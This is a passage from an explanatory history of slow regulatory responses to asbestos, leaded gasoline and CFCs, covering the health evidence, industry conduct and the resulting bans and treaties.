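This is the "rather less than 1 in 8" that Merewether and Price reported. Another bias worked in the opposite direction. All but one of the people examined were still working, so the survey missed those whom the disease had killed or forced to leave.

The survey had no comparison group from outside the industry, but the rise in the share of workers affected, from 0 to 81% with years of service, provided much the same evidence. Age could not explain the rise, since Merewether found similar rates among older and younger workers with similar service. Gee and Greenberg give the share after twenty years as 66%, but the survey's table supports 81%, and Ozonoff, a later commentator, puts it at 80%.

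The government responded in 1931 with the world's first regulations on asbestos dust, together with medical checks and compensation. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process. The people who cut, sprayed and stripped asbestos in ships and buildings got no protection, although Price had warned that any work that raised the dust was dangerous, including shipbuilding. Enforcement was weak even in the factories, with two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules stayed almost unchanged until 1969.

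### Lung cancer and mesothelioma

Asbestosis was only the first disease linked to asbestos. Lynch and Smith (1935) described a 57-year-old American with both asbestosis and lung cancer, and found no earlier report of the combination in an asbestos worker. One case was weak evidence of a link, but more reports followed, and in 1943 Germany began to compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer.

In 1953 Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, asked Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. Doll, already known for his work on smoking, reported in 1955 that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The British government took another thirty years to accept lung cancer from asbestos as an industrial disease, and then only in people who also had asbestosis. This was partly because smoking caused so many lung cancers that the share due to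 asbestos was hard to pick out.

Asbestos and smoking multiply each other's effect on the risk of lung cancer. In figures published in 1979, asbestos alone raised the risk to about 5 times normal, and smoking alone raised it to about 10 times. Smokers who worked with asbestos had over 50 times the normal risk, close to 5 × 10. If the extra risks had only added up, the figure would have been about 14 times (1 + 4 + 9).

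Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, gave a clearer signal because it is normally very rare. In the 1950s a doctor named Sleggs noticed a cluster of cases in the asbestos-mining districts of South Africa and sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They questioned relatives and colleagues of the dead, and by Gee and Greenberg's account found past exposure to asbestos in 45 of 47 cases. Some had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published in 1960. But many people in a mining district will have been exposed to asbestos, whether or not they get cancer. In London, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) addressed this problem by matching 76 mesothelioma patients with 76 other patients from the same hospital, much as Doll and Hill had done for smoking. More than half of the mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos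 or lived with someone who did. A third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

Irving Selikoff, a doctor in the United States, studied insulation workers, whom the British rules had left out. The company that employed his first patients refused him access to its records, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 (86%) had asbestosis, slightly more than the 81% among Merewether's mill workers, though that earlier group numbered only 21. Lung cancer was seven times as common as normal, and several of the men had mesothelioma. By 1964, when Selikoff published, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

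### Why present exposure looked safe

Lung cancer usually appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathed the dust, and mesothelioma after about 40, so the deaths Doll counted in the early 1950s reflected factory conditions around 1930. A manager could truthfully reply that the air was cleaner now. Nobody could test whether it was clean enough until about 1975, and by then the manager's successor could give the same reply about newer improvements. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray had offered the same reassurance in 1906, and a follow-up of Doll's workers, presented at a New York conference in 1964, suggested that the hazard to life might have been "completely eliminated". Less dust did mean less disease, but the reassurance depended on the remaining dust being harmless, and a few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma.

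The industry's growth also hid the disease, because new recruits kept the workforce looking healthy on average, however dangerous a whole career might be. In the factories that Merewether and Price counted, 62% of the workers had been there for less than five years, and Merewether found no fibrosis in anyone that new. The survivors Deane had described also made the work look safer than it was. Turner Brothers' doctor came back from the Canadian mines in 1952 with an assurance that many workers over 70 were still active. In the 1980s British workers were still pointing to the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party.

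Meanwhile, asbestos consumption grew, and imports into what is now the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, a decade after experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma. A British surgeon who trained and worked at a London hospital between 1966 and 1973 breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the building, and died of mesothelioma at 47.

Latency explains much of the false comfort before 1964 but little of the delay afterwards, when few experts doubted the danger. The debate by then was about whether society could do without asbestos. The Lancet, a leading medical journal, claimed in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered, for example by preventing fires. Some of those benefits were real, but the journal gave little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable, and many American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s and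 1950s. Asbestos stayed cheap partly because workers, their families and health services bore most of the cost of the illness it caused. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 rather than 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

### What the companies kept quiet

In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, exchanged letters with Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at its larger rival Johns-Manville, about a trade magazine that wanted to print something on asbestosis. Simpson thought that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better for their firms, and Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. In the 1970s lawyers for sick workers obtained the letters, which became famous as evidence that the companies had known about the disease.

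The letters show that executives knew about asbestosis and preferred to keep quiet about it. They don't show that the executives had secret scientific knowledge, since the British government had been selling Merewether and Price's findings to the public for five years. They also don't show that anyone was hiding a cancer risk, for which the medical evidence in 1935 consisted of a few case reports.

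Evidence that companies withheld findings about cancer comes from later years. By 1949 the industry had two unpublished American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice that had breathed asbestos. When Doll found the tenfold risk in Rochdale, Turner Brothers' directors tried to stop him from publishing. The company's own three investigations of cancer deaths in the district had found nothing. Incompetence may explain that better than deceit, since the company doctor admitted that he knew no statistics. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it. One of its former directors later argued that research, insistent warnings and strict dust control would have saved lives and probably the company too.

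### The bans

France banned asbestos in 1997. Britain adopted a ban in 1998 that took effect in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same. Canada, a major exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost.

The United States took longest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a ban in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck it down in 1991. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. According to EPA's *Risk Management for Asbestos, Part 1*, imports for making chlorine had to stop at once, but the eight plants that still used asbestos have 5 to 12 years to convert, and one nuclear site may keep its asbestos gaskets through 2037.

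In February 2025, the new administration had the court cases against the rule paused, and in June it announced that it would reconsider parts of the rule, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reports that EPA dropped that plan in July. The agency then defended the rule in court.

On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the EPA's asbestos ban. Chemical companies' associations thought the ban went too far, while unions and health groups thought it was too weak. Engelhardt (2026) explained for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of them had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue. The ban therefore remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it is lawful. National Law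 Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* points out that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the rule does not cover asbestos already in American buildings.

People are still dying from past exposure to asbestos. In 2025 the law firm Ogletree Deakins cited an estimate of 40,000 deaths a year in the United States. Any such figure is uncertain, because doctors usually cannot tell from a lung tumour whether asbestos or tobacco caused it.

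The lag between warning and ban depends on which warning starts the clock:

| Starting point | British ban in force (1999) | EU deadline (2005) | US chrysotile rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane's report, 1898 | 101 years | 107 years | 126 years |
| Merewether and Price, 1930 | 69 years | 75 years | 94 years |
| Experts accept mesothelioma link, 1964 | 35 years | 41 years | 60 years |

The figures in the top row are the kind most often quoted, but they are the least fair. Deane's evidence that the dust was dangerous was a reason to control it, which Britain did not require for 33 years. The case for a complete ban rests mainly on the cancers, and the delay in acting on them was 35 years in Britain and 60 in the United States. Even the 60 years overstate how long Americans kept using asbestos as they had before. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions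 of Use* (2024) puts consumption of raw asbestos at less than 0.1% of its peak in the early 1970s, so nearly all of the decline came before the ban.

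## Leaded gasoline

General Motors began putting lead in gasoline to stop engines from knocking. An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston compresses the mixture of fuel and air more tightly before the spark. But with the gasoline of the day, high compression made the mixture burn too violently, with a knock that could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran the company's research, spent years looking for a cure. Iodine worked at about 3% of the fuel and aniline at about 2%, but he could not get enough of either. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) dates the breakthrough to 9 December 1921, when his researchers in Dayton, Ohio, tried tetraethyl lead. This liquid dissolves in gasoline, and one part in 1,300 was enough to stop the knock.

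Kettering acknowledged that alcohols and aromatic fuels also allowed high compression without a knock, according to the US Public Health Service's transcript, *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Motorists in Baltimore were already burning gasoline mixed with benzol, an aromatic fuel that is itself poisonous. Lead had the advantage that a few cubic centimetres treated a gallon of gasoline.

By the early 1920s, doctors had studied lead poisoning in painters, printers and other workers for more than a century. Lead builds up in the bones and can cause colic, anaemia, paralysis and mental illness. It was not yet clear whether the small amounts in exhaust would hurt anyone. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the Public Health Service, warned the Assistant Surgeon General of "a serious menace to the public health". Earlier that year the makers of leaded gasoline had asked Yandell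 Henderson, a Yale physiologist, to investigate. He agreed on condition that they not dictate his work, and by his account they dropped the matter. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

### The refinery deaths and the conference of 1925

The concentrated liquid soon killed workers making it at plants in Dayton and in Deepwater, New Jersey, and in October 1924 it killed five at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes refinery workers dying from violent insanity, and newspapers wrote about "looney gas". Henderson counted 11 to 15 men who had died by May 1925 and another 50 to 100 who had fallen ill. Thomas Midgley, Kettering's colleague, explained that managers had watched for the signs of ordinary lead poisoning, which appeared only after tetraethyl lead had done serious harm.

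The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil, suspended sales on 5 May 1925. On 20 May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought together company representatives, doctors, state officials and trade unionists in Washington. He had no legal power to ban the fuel.

The companies argued that they could make the factories safe and that no motorist had come to harm. DuPont had made about 1.75 million pounds of tetraethyl lead at one plant since July 1924 without a serious mishap, although men had died when it opened another. Health officials in Cleveland and Cincinnati had looked for poisoned garage and filling-station workers and found none. The benefit seemed large, since engines built for the new fuel might go 50% further on a gallon. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof, not fear, should stop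 its development. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau replied that it had been no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed.

Henderson was more worried about the public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his forecast, in a speech that April, that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government woke up to the danger. At the conference he estimated the dose. A man breathes about 4,500 litres of air in ten hours. Busy New York streets had about 1 part of carbon monoxide in 10,000 parts of air, and Henderson calculated that a car using leaded gasoline would emit 1 milligram of lead with every 0.8 litres of that gas. The man would therefore breathe in:

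4,500 × (1/10,000) / 0.8 ≈ 0.56 mg of lead

Henderson rounded this to half a milligram and cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning in the long run. Joseph Aub, a Harvard doctor, calculated that cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year over the United States if every gallon of gasoline contained the additive.

Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and a leading authority on industrial poisons, argued from her experience of factories that lead accumulates slowly and its symptoms are easy to miss. She knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe, even with medical supervision and a conscientious employer, and such supervision would be impossible across a whole country. She asked the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done during the war after a solvent in aircraft coating killed 12 workers.

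Both warnings were extrapolations. The refinery deaths that had caused the alarm were poor evidence about exhaust, because the men had absorbed concentrated tetraethyl lead through their skin and lungs, whereas an engine burns it and emits ordinary lead compounds as dust. Better evidence came from painters and other workers who had breathed or swallowed ordinary lead, usually in larger amounts than a pedestrian would. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, thought this experience showed that there was a hazard, but that only long and careful study of many people could show how great it was.

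Henderson's estimate of the dose was much too high. It implies about 120 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, but a government survey of three cities in 1961–62 found averages of roughly 1 to 3, though levels were higher in heavy traffic. He was right that the harm would spread slowly and that doctors would miss it, but the harm was subtler than the poisoning he expected.

Two delegates proposed that a committee of experts study the question and that sales stop until it reported. An official from Pennsylvania objected that the committee could learn nothing about the effects of a fuel that nobody was using. The conference settled on a resolution that merely endorsed the company's decision to suspend sales. The conference also insisted that only public money pay for the investigation.

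### The study of 252 men

The committee had about seven months. It looked for people who had already used leaded gasoline for some time, and found them in Dayton and Cincinnati. Its investigators examined 252 men in five groups, described in the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Without knowing which fuel each man had used, they checked for symptoms, for stippled red blood cells (a sign of lead absorption) and for lead in the faeces.

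The second-to-last column counts every man whose sample had more than 0.1 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, and the last column counts only those with more than 0.3.

| Group | Men | Above 0.1 mg | Above 0.3 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded gasoline | 36 | 35% | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded gasoline | 77 | 34% | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded | 21 | 47% | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded | 57 | 71% | 15% |
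| Workers in two plants with dangerous lead dust | 61 | 98% | 83% |

The drivers' results were the same with either fuel. Garage workers who handled leaded gasoline had absorbed more lead than those who did not, and the most exposed had absorbed the most, but none showed recognisable lead poisoning. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that states regulated it properly.

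This was a reasonable reading of the results, but the study was too small to give much reassurance about a whole country. Only 134 of the men had used or handled leaded gasoline, typically for about two years. If it had poisoned one man in fifty over that time, the study would still have had a 7% chance of finding no cases among them (0.98¹³⁴ ≈ 0.07). In a city of a million people, the same rate would mean 20,000 cases. The study also included no women or children.

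The committee knew most of this. It warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body caused poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said the government must not let the investigation lapse, and urged Cumming to ask Congress for the money to continue. In January 1926 a second conference, which Hamilton attended, adopted the report unanimously, and leaded gasoline went back on sale. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, the authorities ignored the call for further independent study. For decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, the doctor who advised Ethyl, at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that the lead additive's makers had helped found.

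### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe had told the 1925 conference that nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinions". He promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed that the fuel was an actual hazard to the public. Under what historians call the Kehoe rule, action must wait for proof of harm. Some opponents of AI regulation similarly want evidence of actual damage first. Aub, by contrast, wanted proof that the exhaust was not poisonous before sales resumed.

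Either condition can be impossible to meet. No study can prove that a substance harms nobody, so Aub's condition, taken literally, would keep almost anything off the market. Kehoe's condition works when harm is easy to see and independent researchers are looking for it, but the harm from leaded gasoline was hard to see and its makers funded most of the research.

Kehoe also had a theory of why nobody would find the proof. He held that everyone naturally has some lead in the body and that people excrete about as much as they take in. He thought nobody fell ill until the level in their blood passed a threshold of about 80 micrograms per decilitre. Most people were far below that, so he considered them safe.

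The weakness of the first claim had been visible in 1925. To compare garage workers with men who had never been exposed to leaded gasoline, Kehoe recruited some in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold it. The first ten he tested all had lead in their excreta. Aub and Edsall, whose Harvard group seldom found any in people with no history of exposure, suspected a mistake in the analysis or some exposure that Kehoe had overlooked. Kehoe had run into the same problem with his guinea pigs. The untreated animals contained as much lead as the treated ones, apparently because dust from returned cans of the additive had got into the room. He admitted that contamination had spoiled the animal experiment, but he came to regard lead in people as natural.

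Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, attacked that assumption in a 1965 paper, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*. He had used lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth, and had learned how easily stray lead from air and equipment ruins a measurement. From the amounts of lead in rocks, soil and seawater, he estimated how much people would carry if nobody had mined or smelted it. He concluded that Americans had about 100 times as much. Their average blood level of about 25 micrograms per decilitre was normal only in the sense of being common, and was already almost a third of Kehoe's threshold.

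Patterson's estimate was indirect, and it showed contamination rather than injury. But people could no longer assume that the lead in their blood was harmless because humans had always had that much. The estimate also meant that earlier studies had compared people who had a lot of lead in their bodies with people who had slightly more. A small difference in health between two such groups cannot show that the lead they share is safe.

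### Children's teeth

On 23 February 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to limit lead in gasoline on health grounds, before it had proof of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes the agency's view that the Clean Air Act did not require irrefutable evidence. Few published studies supported the proposal, and the official who drafted it struggled to find scientists who would defend it in public. Ethyl sued over the final rule, and a federal appeals court narrowly upheld it in 1976. The phase-out began partly for a reason unrelated to the warnings of 1925. The agency also wanted unleaded gasoline because lead ruins the catalytic converters that car makers were about to fit to reduce other pollution.

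In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, published stronger evidence of harm. A blood test shows mainly recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so he collected the milk teeth of schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. He compared 58 children whose teeth had high levels of lead with 100 whose teeth had low levels. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about 4 points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and language. Teachers rated more than 2,000 children without knowing their lead levels, and reported problems such as distractibility more often in children with more lead in their teeth.

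No doctor could detect a loss of 4 IQ points in a single child, but the loss matters across a population. If scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of children score below 70. Lowering every score by 4 points raises that share to about 4.2%. Kehoe set his threshold by watching adults for signs of illness, a method that could not have revealed this kind of loss.

Critics asked whether lead was the cause. Poorer children tend to live in older houses with more lead paint, and may score lower for other reasons. Needleman adjusted for several of these, including the mother's IQ, but an expert committee that the Environmental Protection Agency convened in 1983 judged that his results neither supported nor refuted the claim that low levels of lead harmed children. He reanalysed the data, and the agency's advisers later accepted the link. In 1991 two psychologists,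 Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct in selecting and analysing his cases. Both had been expert witnesses for companies in a lawsuit over lead contamination. A University of Pittsburgh panel cleared him of misconduct in 1992, though investigators found errors in the work. The chapter on leaded petrol in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's case histories is partly a participant's account, because Needleman co-wrote it.

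The conclusion no longer depends on Needleman's study. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues, including Needleman, combined data on 1,333 children from seven studies that had followed them from birth or infancy. An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and an increase from 10 to 20 with a loss of 1.9. The harm per microgram seemed greatest at the lowest levels, and nobody has found a safe level. Because these studies are observational, some doubt remains about the size of the effect, especially at the lowest doses.

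### The phase-out and the damage

Americans' blood lead levels fell as refiners added less lead to gasoline. National surveys put the average at 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 and 2.8 in 1988–91, a fall of 78%. Type Investigations (2000) likewise gives a decline of more than 75%. Part of the fall came from food companies, which stopped using lead solder in cans over the same years. But between 1976 and 1980 average blood lead fell by 37%, closely following the decline in lead added to gasoline. If gasoline had been a minor source, as the industry had maintained, blood lead should not have fallen that much so quickly.

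Other countries followed at different speeds. Algeria was the last to sell leaded gasoline for road vehicles, and its filling stations ran out in July 2021, almost a century after the test in Dayton. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Few researchers now dispute that leaded gasoline harmed children's intelligence on a large scale, but estimates of the total damage differ widely. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues calculated that childhood lead exposure, mostly from gasoline, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 per person. Their model applies results from studies of a few thousand children to a whole country over several generations.

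Estimates of deaths are less certain. For 2019, the Global Burden of Disease project attributed about 900,000 deaths worldwide to lead from all sources, including paint, cookware and battery recycling. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, of the World Bank, estimated that lead caused 5.5 million deaths that year from heart disease and stroke alone. Much of the gap comes from their assumption that lead damages the heart in ways other than raising blood pressure.

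The United Nations Environment Programme credits the phase-out with preventing 1.2 million premature deaths and producing $2.4 trillion in benefits each year. Those figures come from a 2011 study that extrapolated from a few countries to the world. The study's most contested estimate is that there were 58 million fewer crimes. Lead may well make children more impulsive, but a 2022 review by Anthony Higney and colleagues found that journals had favoured studies with large effects. After correcting for this, they estimated that falling lead exposure explained between 7% and 28% of the drop in American homicides.

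## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who had defended leaded gasoline in 1925, later led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and in 1930 Midgley demonstrated this to a meeting of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. By 1974 manufacturers were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, for spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams.

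Chlorofluorocarbons threatened ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most ozone is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. There is very little of it. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer 1 millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, according to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency. A typical 300 units would therefore form a layer 3 millimetres thick. AI Impacts cites a United Nations estimate that losing a tenth of the ozone layer would add 300,000 cases of the milder skin cancers and 4,500 of melanoma.

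### The argument of 1974

James Lovelock, a British chemist, sailed to Antarctica in 1971–72 with a very sensitive detector he had invented and found CFC-11 in the air all along the route. He and his co-authors wrote that the gas posed "no conceivable hazard". Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what became of it and gave the problem to Mario Molina, a young researcher in his laboratory. They published their answer in Nature in June 1974. The European Environment Agency dates the signal for action on CFCs to that year, though it acknowledges that people may have missed earlier clues.

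Their argument had four steps:

1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain, react with other gases in the lower air or absorb the sunlight that reaches it. Nearly everything that people release therefore stays in the air, and winds slowly carry it up to the stratosphere.
2. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light that cannot reach the ground breaks the molecules and frees chlorine atoms: CF₂Cl₂ + light → CF₂Cl + Cl.
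3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, making chlorine monoxide: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The last two reactions add up to O₃ + O → 2 O₂. They destroy ozone but leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can start again. The cycle stops when the chlorine reacts with a gas such as methane to form hydrogen chloride. The hydrogen chloride may release the chlorine again, or it may sink into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes it. By a commonly quoted estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it is removed. CFCs could therefore threaten ozone at concentrations below one part per billion, even though ozone is thousands of times more abundant in the stratosphere.

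Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Even if all production stopped, ozone loss would keep growing for a decade or more because CFCs already in the lower atmosphere would still be rising toward the ozone layer. As with asbestos, waiting to see damage before acting would make further damage unavoidable.

| Claim | Evidence in 1974 | Later test |
|---|---|---|
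| CFCs build up in the air | Lovelock's measurements, which roughly matched total production to date | Regular sampling around the world |
| They reach the stratosphere and break up there | Laboratory measurements of the light they absorb; the rest was inference | Balloon samples in 1975 showed them thinning out with height about as expected |
| Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle | Reaction rates from the laboratory; nobody had found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere | Balloon instruments detected it in 1976 |
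| The ozone layer will thin | Calculation only | Measurements over Antarctica in 1985 and over the northern hemisphere in 1988 |

The warning rested on well-measured parts and an inference about how they would work together 30 kilometres up. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently worked out the chlorine cycle while studying rocket exhaust, which made the chemistry more credible. The size of the effect was far less certain.

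### Estimates that rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at a steady rate.

| Year | Eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2 to 20% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The estimates changed because chemists kept remeasuring the rates of reactions used in the calculation. Early in 1976 Rowland and Molina pointed out that chlorine nitrate, a compound that locks up chlorine, lasted longer than they had assumed. The Academy's committee postponed its report by several months to account for this. In 1977 other researchers found that a reaction producing hydroxyl, a fragment of the water molecule, was much faster than previously accepted. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the forecasts of ozone loss rose. In the early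 1980s better data on other reactions reduced the calculated amount of hydroxyl, and the forecasts fell again.

Manufacturers argued against regulating a major industry based on an estimate that could halve or double within three years, especially when no one had measured any ozone loss. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed capping American CFC production, but the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse.

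The critics were right that the central estimates were unreliable, but every estimate was of a loss, and all the later ones fell within the range that the Academy had given in 1976. The measured global loss, about 5% at its worst in the early 1990s, also fell within that range, although emissions had not stayed at the steady level the calculation assumed. A reader of the 1976 report who took the range seriously had little reason to be alarmed in 1979 or relieved in 1984. The revisions could not show whether the models left out something important, because all four calculations dealt almost entirely with reactions between gases.

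### Action before anyone saw a loss

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and many buyers gave them up before the government acted. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate substances that it could "reasonably" expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. This was nearly the opposite of Kehoe's rule on leaded gasoline, which required proof before action. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

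The American ban on CFC propellants in aerosol sprays was an easy first step, because butane and similar gases were cheaper and pump sprays needed no propellant. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts, which the ban did not cover. World production of CFCs fell for a few years and then began to grow again.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, and they set up a procedure for agreeing limits later, but they did not require any cuts in production. The United States and its allies wanted other countries to copy their bans on CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a production ceiling above its factories' current output. Governments signed the convention two months before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone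 hole appeared in print, although AI Impacts lists it among the results of that discovery.

### The hole over Antarctica

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in Nature on 16 May 1985. The Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the 1950s. The October average stayed near 300 Dobson units until the early 1970s but had fallen to about 200 by 1984. A third of the ozone was disappearing each spring and returning by summer. Farman had suspected that the ageing instrument was faulty, but a replacement gave the same low readings.

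A NASA satellite was also recording the ozone loss. Its software marked values below 180 units as probable errors but kept them, contrary to the popular story that it threw them away. NASA's scientists were still checking these readings when the British paper came out. The satellite data then confirmed that the loss covered the whole continent.

The British team blamed chlorine from CFCs, but the reactions they suggested were not the right ones, and the existing models produced nothing like a hole. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, neither of which attacks ozone. As gases, the two hardly react with each other. In the Antarctic winter, however, the stratosphere falls below about −78 °C and thin clouds form there. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, describes how the polar vortex, a ring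 of strong winds around the continent, traps the cold air. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that the two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles:

ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. Chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark, and when sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms.

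There was still a gap in the explanation. The last step of the 1974 cycle requires free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height under a low sun. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina showed in the laboratory that chlorine monoxide can do without them. Two molecules of it join up, and sunlight breaks the pair apart:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

Each chlorine atom then destroys another ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide again, so the overall result is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂.

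Other scientists had explanations that did not involve CFCs. One group thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below. Another thought a peak in solar activity had created extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. The wind theory gave no reason to expect much chlorine monoxide, and the solar theory required a lot of nitrogen oxides. An expedition to McMurdo Station in 1986 found unusually little nitrogen oxides and too much active chlorine for the wind theory to explain.

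The following year NASA flew a converted spy plane from Punta Arenas, Chile, into the vortex at about 18 kilometres. On 23 August its instruments found more than a hundred times the normal amount of chlorine monoxide, while ozone was still close to normal. By 16 September more than half of the ozone at that height was gone. Along the flight path, ozone dropped wherever chlorine monoxide rose, even in small patches near the edge of the vortex. It was hard to explain why the ozone loss followed the chlorine within weeks unless the chlorine had caused it.

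Molina and Rowland had therefore correctly identified the chemicals and the atom responsible, but had not foreseen where and how the worst damage would occur. They expected a gradual worldwide loss of ozone, greatest at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. Satellites later detected a loss at that height, but it was much smaller than the one over Antarctica.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as that flight, so the negotiators could not have known its results. The cause of the hole was still in dispute, although news of the hole must have added to the pressure on them. They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by 1999.

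Halving CFC production would not have been enough, because CFCs last so long that chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising well into the 21st century. But the Montreal Protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments used them to tighten its terms. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. Developing countries had longer to comply and received money from a Multilateral Fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed to provide the fund with $695 million for 2027–29. The Secretariat's head told them that the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

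Governments first acted to protect the ozone layer before scientists had agreed on the cause of the hole, but those early measures, the spray-can ban and the first version of the treaty, were weak. The complete phase-out came after scientists had agreed.

### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, which had made tetraethyl lead in the 1920s, was the world's largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the market. In the 1970s it insisted that the ozone theory was unproven. It also promised, in testimony to Congress and in newspaper advertisements, to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded gasoline.

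DuPont looked for substitutes until about 1980, then largely gave up as the threat of regulation receded. Any replacement would cost several times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy it while CFCs remained legal. In 1986, with regulation likely again, the company restarted the research and supported international limits. An international agreement also suited it better than another American ban, which would have left foreign rivals free to sell CFCs.

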